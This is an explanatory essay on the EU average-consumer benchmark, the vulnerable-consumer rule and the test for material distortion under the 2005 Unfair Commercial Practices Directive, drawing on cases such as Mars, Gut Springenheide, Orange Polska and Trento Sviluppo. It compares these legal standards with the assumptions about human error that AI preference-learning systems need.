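# The EU average-consumer benchmark and the vulnerable-consumer exception as a model of consumer rationality

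## What the EU test does and why it can be compared with preference learning

The average consumer is a hypothetical buyer used in European Union law to judge sales practices. When a consumer authority accuses a trader of unfairness, the court asks how a typical buyer who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect would probably have reacted. Under a second rule, the court considers the average member of a vulnerable group instead if the practice is likely to distort the choices only of people who are particularly open to it. Both rules come from the 2005 Directive on unfair commercial practices. Together they give a public, written account of how well people choose and when not to take their choices at face value. Engineers who build AI systems that learn people's preferences from their choices need a similar account.

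A Polish dispute about phone contracts shows the test at work. Orange Polska, a telecoms company, let customers order a contract at a distance and then sent a courier with the papers. The customer had to decide whether to sign while the courier stood there. UOKiK, the Polish competition and consumer authority, objected that customers must have a chance to review the contract template before signing. Two courts disagreed. According to Beinsured's *Court of Justice of the EU will deal with concluding distance contracts*, they reasoned that a customer who orders a courier has already chosen the product, and could have found the contract on the company's website or asked a consultant to read it out over the phone. The authority appealed to the Polish Supreme Court, which was unsure how to read the 2005 Directive and referred the case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The blog post *ECJ in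 Orange Polska* (2019) summarises the question as whether making the customer decide in front of the courier is an aggressive practice that uses undue influence.

Agence Europe's *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice in contracts* summarises the Court's ruling of 12 June 2019. The practice is not aggressive in all circumstances, and failing to send each customer every model contract beforehand does not by itself make it aggressive, so long as the customer had an opportunity to learn what the contracts contained. It is aggressive if the company or its courier knowingly puts on pressure that significantly impairs the customer's freedom of choice. According to Vogel & Vogel (2019), the Court had in mind conduct such as that of a courier who makes the customer uncomfortable or confuses him, for instance by saying that anyone who delays will get worse terms later.

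The customer's signature looks the same in all these versions. The Court distinguishes them by what the customer could have read and what the courier said. Its ruling does not depend on whether any particular customer was happy with the contract.

### The 2005 Directive

The law's full name is *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005). Each member state must write a directive's content into national law, which then binds traders. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the Directive, the present rules apply to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, including traders established elsewhere, and cover conduct before, during and after a sale. They protect only consumers, so they do not cover a firm that misleads another firm. Except in a few areas such as financial services and property, member states may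 not set stricter rules, even to protect consumers better, so in principle one standard applies across the Union.

"Commercial practice" covers almost anything a trader does, says or leaves unsaid in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product. Examples include an advertisement, the layout of a price list, a courier's instructions and a failure to mention a fee.

Under the general prohibition in Article 5, a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. It must be contrary to professional diligence, roughly the care and honesty one may reasonably expect of a trader, and it must materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour or be likely to do so. Material distortion roughly means impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision so much that they decide differently. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the test uses the average member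 of that group instead of the average consumer.

Only the second condition is about how people choose, while the first is about how traders ought to behave. The general clause prohibits a practice only if both conditions are met, which matters for the comparison with AI. It does not prohibit a careless practice that changes nobody's decision, or a practice that sways many buyers when the trader has met the standard of diligence.

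The Directive then singles out two kinds of unfair practice. Misleading practices distort what the consumer believes, through false statements, true statements presented deceptively, or the omission of information the consumer needs. Aggressive practices restrict the consumer's freedom to act on those beliefs, through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Under Article 9, courts consider factors such as the timing, location, nature and persistence of the practice, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. For both kinds, the court must also decide whether the practice would probably lead the average consumer to make a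 transactional decision, such as buying, paying for or keeping a product, that they would not otherwise have made.

Annex I blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Any practice not on the list needs a case-by-case assessment. One entry is inertia selling, in which a trader demands payment for something the consumer never asked for. The Court applied it to companies in Italy that sold SIM cards with paid services, such as voicemail or internet access, already switched on. Agence Europe's *Selling SIM cards containing pre activated chargeable services* reports that the Court held that a buyer who did not know about the services or their cost cannot have freely chosen them, even though the buyer chose to buy the card. Even for this blacklisted practice, the Court left it to the Italian court to determine the average consumer's typical reaction.

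### Who decides what

National courts decide these cases. When a national court is unsure what EU law means, it can suspend its proceedings and ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Court of Justice interprets the law, and the national court applies that interpretation to the dispute. Courts whose decisions cannot be appealed must ask, subject to some exceptions. In *Case C-767/23, Remling* (2026), which came from a Dutch court, the Court of Justice held that a last-instance court relying on one of those exceptions must give its reasons.

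In some cases, one of the Court's Advocates General publishes an opinion before the Court rules. There are eleven Advocates General, according to Eurofound, an EU agency. They advise the judges, impartially and in public, on how to decide. According to a European Parliament briefing, their opinions do not bind the Court, but lawyers commonly regard them as influential. The opinions tend to explain more than the judgments do, so it is tempting to quote them as if they were the law.

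*Compass Banca*, a case about an Italian bank that offered insurance alongside its loans, is a warning against that. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* (Emiliou, 2024) organised its whole discussion of the average consumer around a contrast with *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) points out that the Court's reasoning in its judgment seven months later did not mention *homo economicus*, though the Court too rejected the idea that the average consumer is perfectly rational.

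The national court finally decides how the consumer would react, because the Court of Justice only interprets the law. Whether Orange Polska's customers could read the contract in advance, and what its couriers said to them, are questions of fact. The Directive's recitals (the explanatory clauses at its head) also tell national courts to use their own judgement in working out how the average consumer would typically react. The national authority must establish that a practice is aggressive, and Emiliou stresses that the trader does not have to prove the opposite.

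This division of labour makes it harder to treat the law as a model of consumer behaviour, because no single document contains the whole model. The Court decides which influences on a decision may count, and national judges decide how strong those influences were in a given case. Hinrichs and De Hert expect those judges to diverge.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2005 Directive with a regulation, an EU law that applies directly without 27 national versions. The proposal's name, the Digital Fairness Act, is a little misleading, since the text would govern shops and doorstep sales as much as websites, a
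point criticised in Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). The European Commission says that the proposal keeps the substance of the Directive, including the general clause and the Annex I list. It also rewords the vulnerability test and adds rules on addictive design, influencer marketing and "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that manipulate the user. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) also mentions rights for consumers who use an AI agent to buy things. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both have to act on it, and neither had taken a position when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reviewed it on 12 November. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's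 stance on digital rulebook updates*, still described it as a new proposal on 23 November, and it remains a proposal in early December. The new rules would apply only twelve months after entering into force, and until then courts will continue to apply the 2005 Directive.

### What a preference learner has to assume

A preference learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or actions. An online shop's recommender, for example, learns from purchases. Chatbot developers show people two answers to the same question, record which one they pick, and train the chatbot to give more answers like it. Both systems observe only choices, and a choice depends on what the person wants and on how well the person manages to choose it in that setting.

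Suppose a system could learn customers' preferences only from Orange Polska's signed contracts. The customers may have signed because they wanted the contract, or many of them may have wanted a day to think and signed because a courier was waiting. Both explanations predict the same signatures, so more contracts signed under the same conditions would not help the system distinguish between them.

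Varying the setting can show that it affects people's choices, but not which setting brings out what they want. Suppose 80 in 100 customers sign a contract when a courier brings the papers, and 60 in 100 sign when the papers come by post. The courier may have pushed 20 people into a contract they would rather have avoided, or 20 people who wanted the contract may have forgotten to send back the posted form. To decide between these explanations, the learner needs a premise about human error, which it cannot get from the signatures.

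A system that leaves out the premise about error in effect assumes that people make no errors. It would take every signature to mean that the customer wanted the contract, and conclude that couriers satisfy more customers than the post does. If it designed the sales process, it would send more couriers. Allowing for random slips only partly solves the problem. Random slips go in both directions, so over many choices they make the estimate of what people want less precise without shifting it much, whereas the errors a pushy courier causes nearly all favour signing. The formal versions of these assumptions are called noise models, though errors that mostly go one way aren't really noise.

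A court applying the 2005 Directive is in a similar position. It knows that the customer signed but not what the customer was thinking, and it has to decide whether a typical customer would have signed anyway. The law addresses this by naming conditions under which choice goes wrong: the trader withheld something the buyer needed to know, presented true information in a deceptive way, or used a position of power to apply pressure. The court condemns the practice if one of these conditions is present and would probably have changed the average consumer's decision. If none is present, the choice stands.

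This makes the standard a candidate for the missing premise. Its conditions mostly describe the setting, such as whether the contract was on the website or whether the courier threatened worse terms, so an observer can often check them without first knowing what the customer wanted. The premise also comes from a legislature and about two decades of disputes, not from the data, so adopting it would not make a learner's inference circular.

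The Directive aims to stop unfair practices, and it does not go on to say that choices made under them are weak evidence of what people want. That inference is natural, since material distortion by definition involves decisions that people would not otherwise have taken, but it needs care for two reasons. First, the Directive covers only errors that traders cause. A customer who misreads a fair offer has no complaint under it, but the mistaken purchase still appears in a preference learner's data. Second, the law's idea of a reasonable buyer was never purely a description of buyers. Emiliou traces it to cases in which the Court weighed the risk of misleading consumers against the free movement of goods between member states. The line between a sound choice and an impaired one therefore depends partly on how much burden it is fair to place on traders, and a preference learner that used the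 same line would adopt that compromise too.

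## The reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect consumer

Article 2 of the 2005 Directive defines "consumer" and "trader" but not "average consumer". The description that courts use comes from recital 18, which adopts the Court of Justice's phrase "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The Court usually repeats the whole phrase and seldom explains the separate words, so readers have to work out what each word requires from what the Court has expected buyers to know, notice and doubt.

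### The words of the formula

Suppose a manufacturer prints "30% less sugar" in large letters on the front of a cereal box and "than our previous recipe" in small print on the back. A well-informed buyer already knows relevant facts, for instance that most breakfast cereals contain sugar. An observant buyer looks closely and may turn the box round. A circumspect buyer is sceptical, wonders what the 30% is measured against, and does not conclude that the cereal is good for the teeth. A buyer can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, a dietitian in a hurry may know a great deal about nutrition but notice little on the box, and a patient reader may read the whole box and believe all of it.

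"Reasonably" means that the court neither credits the buyer with a dietitian's knowledge nor makes allowances for someone who barely glances at the box, but the word gives little guidance between those limits. "Average" means that the court asks what one imagined person, standing for everyone who might see the box, would have understood. If a particular buyer complains that the box deceived her, her own misunderstanding does not decide the matter, since she may be unusually quick or unusually slow.

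Recital 18 adds to the formula by describing the average consumer as "notional" and "typical", a construct meant to resemble ordinary buyers. It also tells courts to take social, cultural and linguistic factors into account, because a word may imply more in one language than in another. A national court may therefore find that a name misleads the average German consumer even though it misleads nobody in France.

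The recital also contains the sentence "The average consumer test is not a statistical test." The law therefore sets no share of misled buyers at which a practice becomes unfair, and national judges must work out the typical reaction but need not count how many consumers had it. This is a little odd, because counting is the usual way to find out what is typical. If 70 in 100 shoppers thought that the cereal had 30% less sugar than rival brands, most people would call that the typical reaction, but the recital does not require a court to agree.

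### How the benchmark grew out of free trade

The Court developed the formula in disputes over imported goods, not by studying shoppers. In these disputes, a national rule against misleading buyers also kept out products lawfully sold elsewhere in the European Community, the EU's forerunner.

The starting point is *Cassis de Dijon* (1979). German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, so the authorities refused to let the retailer Rewe sell a French blackcurrant liqueur that contained between 15% and 20%. Germany argued, among other things, that the minimum protected consumers against unfair practices by producers. The Court replied that the seller could print the alcohol content on the label. In *Verein gegen Unwesen in Handel und Gewerbe Köln e.V. v Mars GmbH* (1995) (*Mars*), it restated the general rule that a member state may keep an obstacle to trade for consumer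 protection or fair trading only if the obstacle is proportionate to that aim and no measure less restrictive of trade would achieve it.

A label can replace a ban only if buyers read labels. The reasoning in *Cassis* therefore already depended on a fairly attentive buyer, although the Court had not yet described one.

German courts applied a more protective standard. A regional court in Cologne, quoted in the European Court of Justice's *Estée Lauder Cosmetics GmbH & Co. OHG v Lancaster Group GmbH* (2000), explained that German case law prohibited a cosmetic's name if it misled a "not inconsiderable" number of consumers, approximately 10% to 15%. Dauses (1998), in *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, complained that the German courts portrayed the consumer as helpless, immature and easy for any advertisement to mislead, and that real Germans were nothing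 like this.

That criticism is a little unfair to the German rule, which does not depend on a low opinion of the typical buyer. A judge may believe that 85 in 100 shoppers understand a name well and still want to protect the other 15. If a name misleads 30 in 100, a court with a 15% threshold bans it, while a court that looks only at the typical reaction may well allow it, even if the two courts agree about how shoppers behave.

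The German threshold came before the European Court of Justice in *Clinique* (1994). Estée Lauder had sold its Clinique cosmetics in Germany as "Linique" since 1972 because it feared that German courts would object to the real name, which resembles "Klinik", the German word for a hospital. When the company decided to save money by using one name everywhere, a trade association sued, arguing that buyers would expect medicinal effects. The Berlin court considered commissioning a survey and said it would have to ban the name if some 10 to 20% of consumers were misled. It first asked the European Court of Justice whether Community law allowed such a ban.

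The Court held, without waiting for a survey, that the name's medical associations were not misleading enough to justify a ban. It reasoned that the company sold the range in Germany through perfumeries and department stores, not pharmacies, and presented the products as cosmetics. Buyers in other countries apparently did not take them for medicines.

Advocate General Gulmann, who advised the Court in the case, had found these arguments cogent but recommended that the Berlin court weigh them instead. He thought that each member state could largely choose its own level of protection, and that a name that is harmless in one language may mislead in another. He would not have ruled out a ban in advance if the survey showed that enough Germans misunderstood the name. The disagreement was more about whether Germany could insist on protecting a minority who misread the word "Clinique" than about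 how Germans read it.

In *Mars*, decided the following year, the Court was more definite about what buyers know. Mars was importing ice-cream bars from France in wrappers marked "+ 10%", during a short Europe-wide campaign in which every bar was 10% larger. The coloured band with the marking covered considerably more than 10% of the wrapper. An association against unfair competition accepted that the figure was correct, as did everyone else, but argued that many consumers would think the bar had grown as much as the band suggested. The Court answered that reasonably circumspect consumers "may be deemed to know" that the size of such a marking need not match the size of the increase.

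The association also argued that buyers would assume the price had stayed the same. The Court found no evidence that anyone had raised the price, and held that the mere possibility of a rise could not justify a general ban. Germany could still act against proven deception. The Court required evidence for the claim that traders might mislead buyers about the price, but cited none for its own statement about what buyers know. Researchers have since tested that statement in an experiment.

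The full formula appears in the European Court of Justice's *Gut Springenheide* (1998). A German company sold eggs in boxes labelled "6-Korn – 10 frische Eier" ("six-grain – 10 fresh eggs"), with a slip inside praising the feed's effect on the eggs. The company said the six cereals made up 60% of the feed. A German appeal court held that the label and the slip would lead a significant proportion of consumers to believe, wrongly, that the hens ate only the six cereals and that the eggs had special qualities. The company objected that the court had no expert opinion to support this finding.

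Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice whether judges should find out what consumers actually expect, if necessary by a survey, or use an "objectified" buyer whom only legal interpretation can define. If actual expectations counted, it also asked whether the views that mattered were those of the informed average consumer or the casual one, and what percentage of those consumers had to be misled.

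The Court did not quite choose between an objectified buyer and actual consumers. It told national courts to go by the "presumed expectations" of the average consumer, whom it described in the words that recital 18 later took over. It added that they should generally be able to do this without a survey, as the Court itself had done, but could order one if they had particular difficulty. National law would then determine what percentage was enough. The word "presumed" suggests an objectified buyer, but allowing surveys suggests that the views of actual consumers also matter.

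In *Gut Springenheide*, the Court presented the formula as the test it had already been applying, and cited *Clinique* and *Mars* among its examples. Neither judgment contains the full phrase. *Mars* refers to reasonably circumspect consumers, and in *Clinique* the Court reasoned from where and how the goods were sold. The formula therefore gave a common description to decisions that the Court had reached through rather different reasoning.

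Two years later, in *Estée Lauder*, the Court explained that it had used the average-consumer test when it had to balance the danger of deceiving buyers against free trade in goods, and that the test rested on the principle of proportionality. Estée Lauder, which had earlier defended the name "Clinique" against German strictness, was now relying on that strictness to attack a competitor. Lancaster was selling a firming cream with "lifting" in its name, and Estée Lauder said the word made buyers expect something like surgery. By the time the case reached Luxembourg, the alleged error was more modest, that buyers would expect the effect to last.

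The Court left the Cologne court to apply the test to the cream. That court had to ask whether "lifting" might mean something different to Germans for social, cultural or linguistic reasons, and whether the instructions made it clear that the effect was short-lived. At first sight, the Court said, the average consumer "ought not to expect" a lasting effect. It also noted that a mistake about this cream could not endanger public health. The Court might therefore expect less vigilance from buyers where a mistake could make them ill, although it did not say so.

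The Court never declared the German percentages unlawful. The Cologne court had asked whether 10% to 15% was too low, and the Court left the figure to national law. But it changed whose understanding mattered. The test now concerned a single imagined consumer, who is either misled or not, which is hard to reconcile with any percentage. Recital 18 seems to settle the point in favour of the imagined consumer by stating that the test is not statistical.

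### Attention that depends on the product

The buyer in these import cases is described in the same way whether the product is an egg or a face cream. Trade mark law made the description more realistic. In the European Court of Justice's *Lloyd Schuhfabrik Meyer & Co. GmbH v Klijsen Handel BV* (1999), a German shoemaker called Lloyd wanted to stop a Dutch competitor from using the name "Loint's" for shoes in Germany. The law protected Lloyd if the public was likely to confuse the two names.

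The Court repeated the formula from *Gut Springenheide* but qualified it by adding that the average consumer rarely sees two brands side by side and has to rely on an imperfect memory of one of them. The consumer normally takes in a brand as a whole, without analysing the details. The level of attention is also likely to vary with the kind of product, so a person can study a car's specifications for weeks, pick up washing-up liquid with little thought, and be reasonably observant both times.

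A later dispute about olive oil shows how little attention the average consumer may be expected to pay. Two Spanish brands, Carbonell and La Española, had labels that each showed a woman in traditional dress sitting in an olive grove. The EU's trade mark office thought that nobody would confuse them, because the names were completely different. The court now called the General Court disagreed in 2007, and the Court of Justice upheld its decision on appeal in 2009. The General Court reasoned that olive oil is an everyday product in Spain, so buyers pay little attention to how it looks. In its view, they move quickly through the supermarket, often do not read everything on the label, and take the bottle that looks like the one they want.

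Puttemans, in *The Average Consumer's Degree of Attention in Trade Mark Cases*, discusses a case about telephones with amplified sound, in which the General Court found that people with impaired hearing pay a high degree of attention to a phone's technical features because they depend on them. She finds it paradoxical that trade mark law indirectly protects "rushed and negligent" buyers of everyday goods better than people with disabilities or people making a major purchase, since courts are less likely to find confusion when they assume buyers are careful.

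These results can be defended as a description of how consumers behave, because people who depend on a feature probably do check it. The olive-oil judgment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the law expects care, because the court accepted hurried shopping as a fact about supermarkets and did not blame the shopper for it. But a trade mark case is a dispute between two firms over a name, and the hurried shopper's confusion helps the older brand. A court might be less indulgent when the same shopper misunderstands an advertisement. Puttemans notes, however, that in *Lloyd* Advocate General Jacobs wanted the same criteria in both fields, because he feared that too much trade mark protection would divide the single market again.

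### A description of buyers or a demand on them?

These judgments have left lawyers disagreeing about whether the formula describes how ordinary buyers think or sets a standard of care that buyers must meet if they want the law's protection. If it is a description, evidence about buyers could prove a court wrong, but if it is a standard, such evidence shows only that many people fall short of it.

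Those who read the benchmark as a description of real consumers can cite recital 18 of the 2005 Directive, which refers to the "typical consumer" and the "typical reaction". They can also point out that the Court allows surveys, which would be pointless if the benchmark had nothing to do with real people, and that courts take account of language, imperfect memory and how people shop for olive oil. The Directive also requires courts to judge whether a practice is likely to change what consumers do, which they could not do with a benchmark that ignored consumers' actual behaviour.

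The other side can point to the Court's wording. Consumers "may be deemed to know" something in *Mars* and "ought not to expect" something in *Estée Lauder*, and "ought" sets a standard rather than describing what people do. The Court also reached its conclusion about ice-cream wrappers without asking any buyers. The origin of the test also favours this reading. If the Court was asking how far a country may restrict trade to prevent deception, it was deciding how to divide a burden between traders and buyers, which psychology alone cannot settle. *The Steady Creep of an Average Consumer as a Reference Consumer* (Luzak, 2020) treats the benchmark as a high standard and refers to a body of academic work on how poorly it matches actual consumer behaviour.

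The demanding reading best fits cases the Court of Justice decided itself, such as *Clinique* and *Mars*, while the descriptive reading best fits those it sent back to a national court with a list of circumstances to consider, such as *Lloyd*. *Estée Lauder* contains both within one sentence. The formula is most plausibly a mixture, in which courts start from how people ordinarily perceive things but make no allowance for consumers who take less than a certain level of care.

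Some experimental evidence suggests that people's judgements of what is reasonable mix the average with the ideal. In three experiments, Tobia (2018), *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, collected judgements of the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of various things, such as the delay before a criminal trial or the interest rate on a loan. The reasonable amount generally fell between the other two. For the delay before trial, participants put the average at 17 weeks, the ideal at 7 and the reasonable at 10. For the time within which a buyer can return a product for a refund, the figures were 4, 6 and 5 weeks. The average and the ideal together predicted judgements of the reasonable amount better than either did alone.

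On these figures, the reasonable refund period is halfway from the average to the ideal, and the reasonable delay is about seven-tenths of the way. The position of "reasonable" between what people do and what they should do therefore varies from case to case.

Tobia was writing about American law, but Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, extended the work to 2,351 people in ten countries, six of them in the EU (Germany, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain). The study found a shared core in how people judge reasonableness, across languages, legal systems and levels of legal expertise. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that the evidence counts against two rival accounts: that ordinary people equate the reasonable with whatever passes a cost-benefit test, and that they equate it with a demanding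 moral standard.

These experiments tested judgments about reasonable delays and refund periods, not reasonable attentiveness, so they do not show how a German judge pictures a reasonably observant shopper. If judges use "reasonably" in the same way, the consumer they imagine will be somewhat more careful than most real consumers and somewhat less careful than a perfect one. The law will then disregard common mistakes that this imagined consumer would not make.

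Whether the benchmark describes consumers or makes a demand of them matters for a buyer who is typical but careless. A hypothetical buyer, Anna, picks up one of the Mars bars at a kiosk, sees the large coloured band, and expects about a quarter more ice cream without thinking about the printed "+10%". In this example, 60 in 100 customers do the same. If the benchmark is a description, the wrapper misleads the average consumer, because Anna is typical. If it is a demand, the wrapper is acceptable and she should have thought harder. Under the reasoning in *Mars*, Anna loses, and evidence that 60% of customers made the same mistake would not necessarily change the result.

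Courts seem readier to excuse inattention than credulity, at least in adults who belong to no vulnerable group. The olive-oil case may therefore not help Anna, even though an ice-cream bar is at least as trivial a purchase as a bottle of oil. The oil buyer overlooks a detail, whereas Anna sees the band and draws an unjustified conclusion from it. Her mistake is hard to separate from inattention, though, because she might have drawn the right conclusion if she had attended to the figure.

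Anna's purchase is legally valid, but she decided that 25% more ice cream was worth the price, when the offer was only 10% more. A preference learner that took "not misled in the legal sense" to mean "understood the offer" would misread her choice, and in this example it would misread the choices of 60 customers in 100. To use the benchmark safely, the system's designers would have to know how far it describes real consumers in the type of case at hand, and they cannot learn this from the formula.

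### The spread to contract terms

The 2005 Directive uses the average consumer to judge how traders attract and keep customers. The Court has since used the same standard to judge whether people can understand their contracts, under laws that do not mention it. Luzak traces this use to *Kásler*, a 2014 case about a loan in a foreign currency. The contract used the bank's buying rate for the currency in one calculation and its selling rate in another, and the borrowers bore the difference. The directive on unfair contract terms requires written terms to be plain and intelligible. The Court told the national court to ask whether an average consumer, reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, would have known about the two rates and could have worked out what they would cost. Advocate General Wahl, who had introduced the benchmark in his opinion, doubted that such a person would know.

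A high benchmark works against the borrower here. The more the average consumer is assumed to understand, the more terms count as transparent, which leaves a real borrower who did not understand the contract with fewer grounds to challenge it.

The Court then applied the benchmark in other areas. According to Luzak, it has used the benchmark to decide whether the mandatory information would fit on an advertising leaflet in a legible type size, and whether consumers who see a phone number on a website would think they may use it to cancel. In a dispute over a defective tent, the Court even used the benchmark to ask whether the cost of returning the tent would deter a buyer from claiming his rights, which has little to do with how observant or circumspect he is.

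Luzak accepts that courts need some reference person. Firms write standard terms for thousands of customers, and few people sue over small sums, so consumer organisations and authorities must be able to challenge a term without presenting a particular victim. She objects to how capable courts assume this person to be. The directive on unfair terms exists to protect the weaker party, and it requires courts to consider all the circumstances of the contract, which suggests that they should consider the actual borrower. It does not require the reference person to be as capable as the average consumer of the 2005 Directive.

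She also finds the Court's reasons weak. In *Romano*, a 2019 case about financial services sold at a distance, the Court justified using the benchmark by citing an earlier judgment that had itself borrowed it. The Advocate General in that case reasoned from the definition of "consumer", which several directives share, to "average consumer", which only one of them contained. The first term identifies who has consumer rights, namely people acting outside their trade or profession, and implies nothing about how alert they are. The Court also appealed to the need for uniform law across Europe. Luzak replies that national courts value the benchmark for its flexibility, so sharing it will not make their decisions uniform. She would leave the choice of benchmark to the legislature, after a review of research on consumer behaviour.

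Her argument about the level is stronger than her argument about individual circumstances, at least where many customers sue together. Agence Europe's *Transparency of 'floor' clauses in mortgage loans may be reviewed* reports that in *Caixabank*, a Spanish case from 2024, an association of bank customers sued 101 financial institutions over clauses that stopped mortgage rates from falling below a set minimum. The borrowers had signed at different times and had little in common. The Court held that this variety was the reason to use the average consumer, because no court could examine what each borrower had understood.

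The Court added that the average consumer's perception may have changed over the years. The Spanish Supreme Court therefore had to check whether the collapse in interest rates, or its own 2013 judgment that such clauses were not transparent, had made borrowers more attentive and better informed. A clause that the average borrower overlooked in one year might have been plain to the average borrower a few years later, after it had been in the news. This part of the ruling favours the descriptive reading, since a pure standard of care would not change with interest rates.

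## Material distortion, the law's test for an impaired choice

Once a court has an average consumer in mind, it must decide how the trader's practice would affect that person's choice. The 2005 Directive's term for a harmful effect is material distortion. Under Article 2(e), a trader materially distorts consumers' behaviour by using a practice to "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", causing the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. The amended version in force since 27 September 2026 adds definitions for environmental claims but keeps the 2005 definition of material distortion.

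### The comparison in Article 2(e)

Suppose a dealer advertises an electric bicycle with a range of 100 km when its actual range is 60 km. A customer who believes the advertisement cannot weigh the actual range against the price, so the claim impairs her ability to make an informed decision. If she often rides 80 km in a day, the impairment is not trivial. But to find a material distortion, a court must also conclude that the claim would probably change a typical customer's decision. It therefore has to compare what customers would decide with and without seeing the claim.

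Material distortion requires both an impaired ability to make an informed decision and a changed decision. A generous discount changes decisions by bringing in customers who would otherwise have stayed at home, but they know what they are paying and what they are getting. In recital 6, the European Parliament and Council therefore left traders free to use incentives, product placement and branding that influence buyers without impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A false claim about the name of the bicycle factory's founder misinforms customers but probably doesn't change their decisions.

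Emiliou points out that Article 2(e) refers only to the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and does not assume that she would have made one if the trader had behaved properly. A customer can therefore be the victim of a distortion even if she would have skimmed an honest specification, misunderstood half of it and bought a rival's bicycle on impulse. If a preference learner could somehow observe her undistorted choice, that choice would be free of the dealer's influence but would still reflect her own mistakes.

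A practice only has to be likely to distort consumers' decisions. Under Article 11, a court or authority can stop an unfair practice before the trader has started it, without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader was dishonest or careless. The court then has to predict what consumers would decide both with the practice and without it. According to van Boom (2016), in *Unfair Commercial Practices*, the Directive's notion of causality is hypothetical rather than factual, because it depends on what the average consumer would have done, not on what actual consumers did or would have done. He objects to the Commission's view that this consumer is a normative yardstick rather than a statistical one. He thinks this view gives courts a reason not to investigate how markets work, and that their findings may be "mere conjecture".

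He is right about the incentive, but some conjecture is unavoidable. A court that waited for customers to react would see only what they did with the practice in place, and would still have to guess what they would have done without it. Evidence about real consumers can improve that guess.

### False information and the trip to the shop

The comparison also depends on what counts as a decision. A transactional decision can concern whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or whether to exercise a contractual right. A decision not to act also counts. The European Commission (2016), in guidance it replaced in 2021, gave examples from long after the sale. The Polish authority fined a debt collection agency for misleading debtors about the consequences of not paying at once, and the Italian authority fined a telecoms company that delayed and blocked customers'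 moves to another provider.

The leading judgment on decisions before the sale is the Court of Justice's *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013). In March 2008 a group of Italian supermarkets launched a two-week promotion with a leaflet promising reductions of up to 50%. A shopper who went to the supermarket in Trento during the promotion found that one of the promoted products, a laptop, was not available. He or she complained to the AGCM, the Italian competition authority, which fined the two companies behind the offer. The companies appealed, eventually to the Council of State.

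That court's difficulty came partly from translation. Article 6 covers information that is false or likely to deceive, then adds the condition about a changed decision. In English the condition begins "and in either case", so it applies to both. The Italian and German versions have wording closer to "and in any case", which left the Council of State unsure whether the effect on the decision was an additional requirement or a separate way for a practice to be misleading.

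The Court held that a false statement is misleading in the legal sense only if it is also likely to cause the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. It reasoned that misleading practices are a kind of unfair practice, and that a practice is unfair only if it is likely to distort what consumers do.

This makes an authority's task harder, but the Court also made it easier by reading "transactional decision" broadly. The term covers any decision directly related to whether to buy, in particular the decision to enter the shop. The shop had no laptops to sell, so it would have been difficult to show that the leaflet would make anyone buy one. The authority only had to show that the leaflet would probably bring in average consumers who would otherwise have stayed away. Most advertisements are meant to do that, so the additional requirement may not protect many traders who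 publish false ones. A preference learner trained only on purchases would miss this kind of distortion, because its data would not include consumers who went to the shop and bought nothing.

The Digital Fairness Act proposal would clarify that continuing to use a service is also a transactional decision, as four academics explain in Tech Policy Press. Spending an extra half-hour on a video app would then presumably count as one, even if the user pays nothing.

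### Diligence and freedom of choice

To breach the general clause, a practice must also fall short of professional diligence, which the Directive defines in terms of honest market practice and good faith in the trader's field. Van Boom describes this as a normative standard of care or competence that does not cover taste and decency. Under recital 20, a sector's own mandatory requirements are evidence of what diligence involves.

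The diligence requirement matters less than its place in the general clause suggests. Van Boom explains that once a practice meets the criteria for a misleading or aggressive practice, a court does not also test it against the general clause, which is a safety net for other practices. A dealer who took every reasonable care in checking the bicycle's range can therefore still have misled customers if the figure is wrong and likely to change their decisions. This is a little hard to reconcile with *Trento Sviluppo*, in which the Court said that misleading practices must combine all the elements of unfairness, which include a lack of diligence. Perhaps the Court regards deceiving a customer as a failure of diligence in itself.

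The trader's care does not matter in these cases. This is convenient for a preference learner, because how carefully the dealer checked the figure is irrelevant to what the customer wanted.

The wording for aggressive practices refers to freedom instead of information. Under Article 8, harassment, coercion or undue influence must be likely to change the average consumer's decision by significantly impairing his "freedom of choice or conduct". For example, a fully informed customer may buy a bicycle only because the salesman will not leave her house.

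The word "conduct" extends the protection to people who have made up their minds but cannot easily act. Article 9 lists onerous obstacles that a trader imposes on customers who want to cancel or switch. If a gym accepts cancellations only in person on weekday mornings, a member's failure to cancel is very weak evidence that she wants to stay.

The distinction between information and freedom is blurred because the definition of undue influence refers to the ability to make an informed decision. The Directive also leaves unclear whether impairing something "significantly", as Article 8 requires, means impairing it more than "appreciably".

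### Impaired choices and bad choices

None of these tests depends on whether the purchase was a good one. A court examines how the consumer came to decide and leaves the merits of the purchase to the consumer. Recital 14 does connect the two, by referring to an "informed and thus efficient choice". According to van Boom, Garde and Akseli in *Introduction*, the thinking is that consumers who receive correct and meaningful information make undistorted decisions, which can then be assumed to follow their preferences. But three imaginary buyers of the electric bicycle show how far an impaired choice can differ from a bad purchase.

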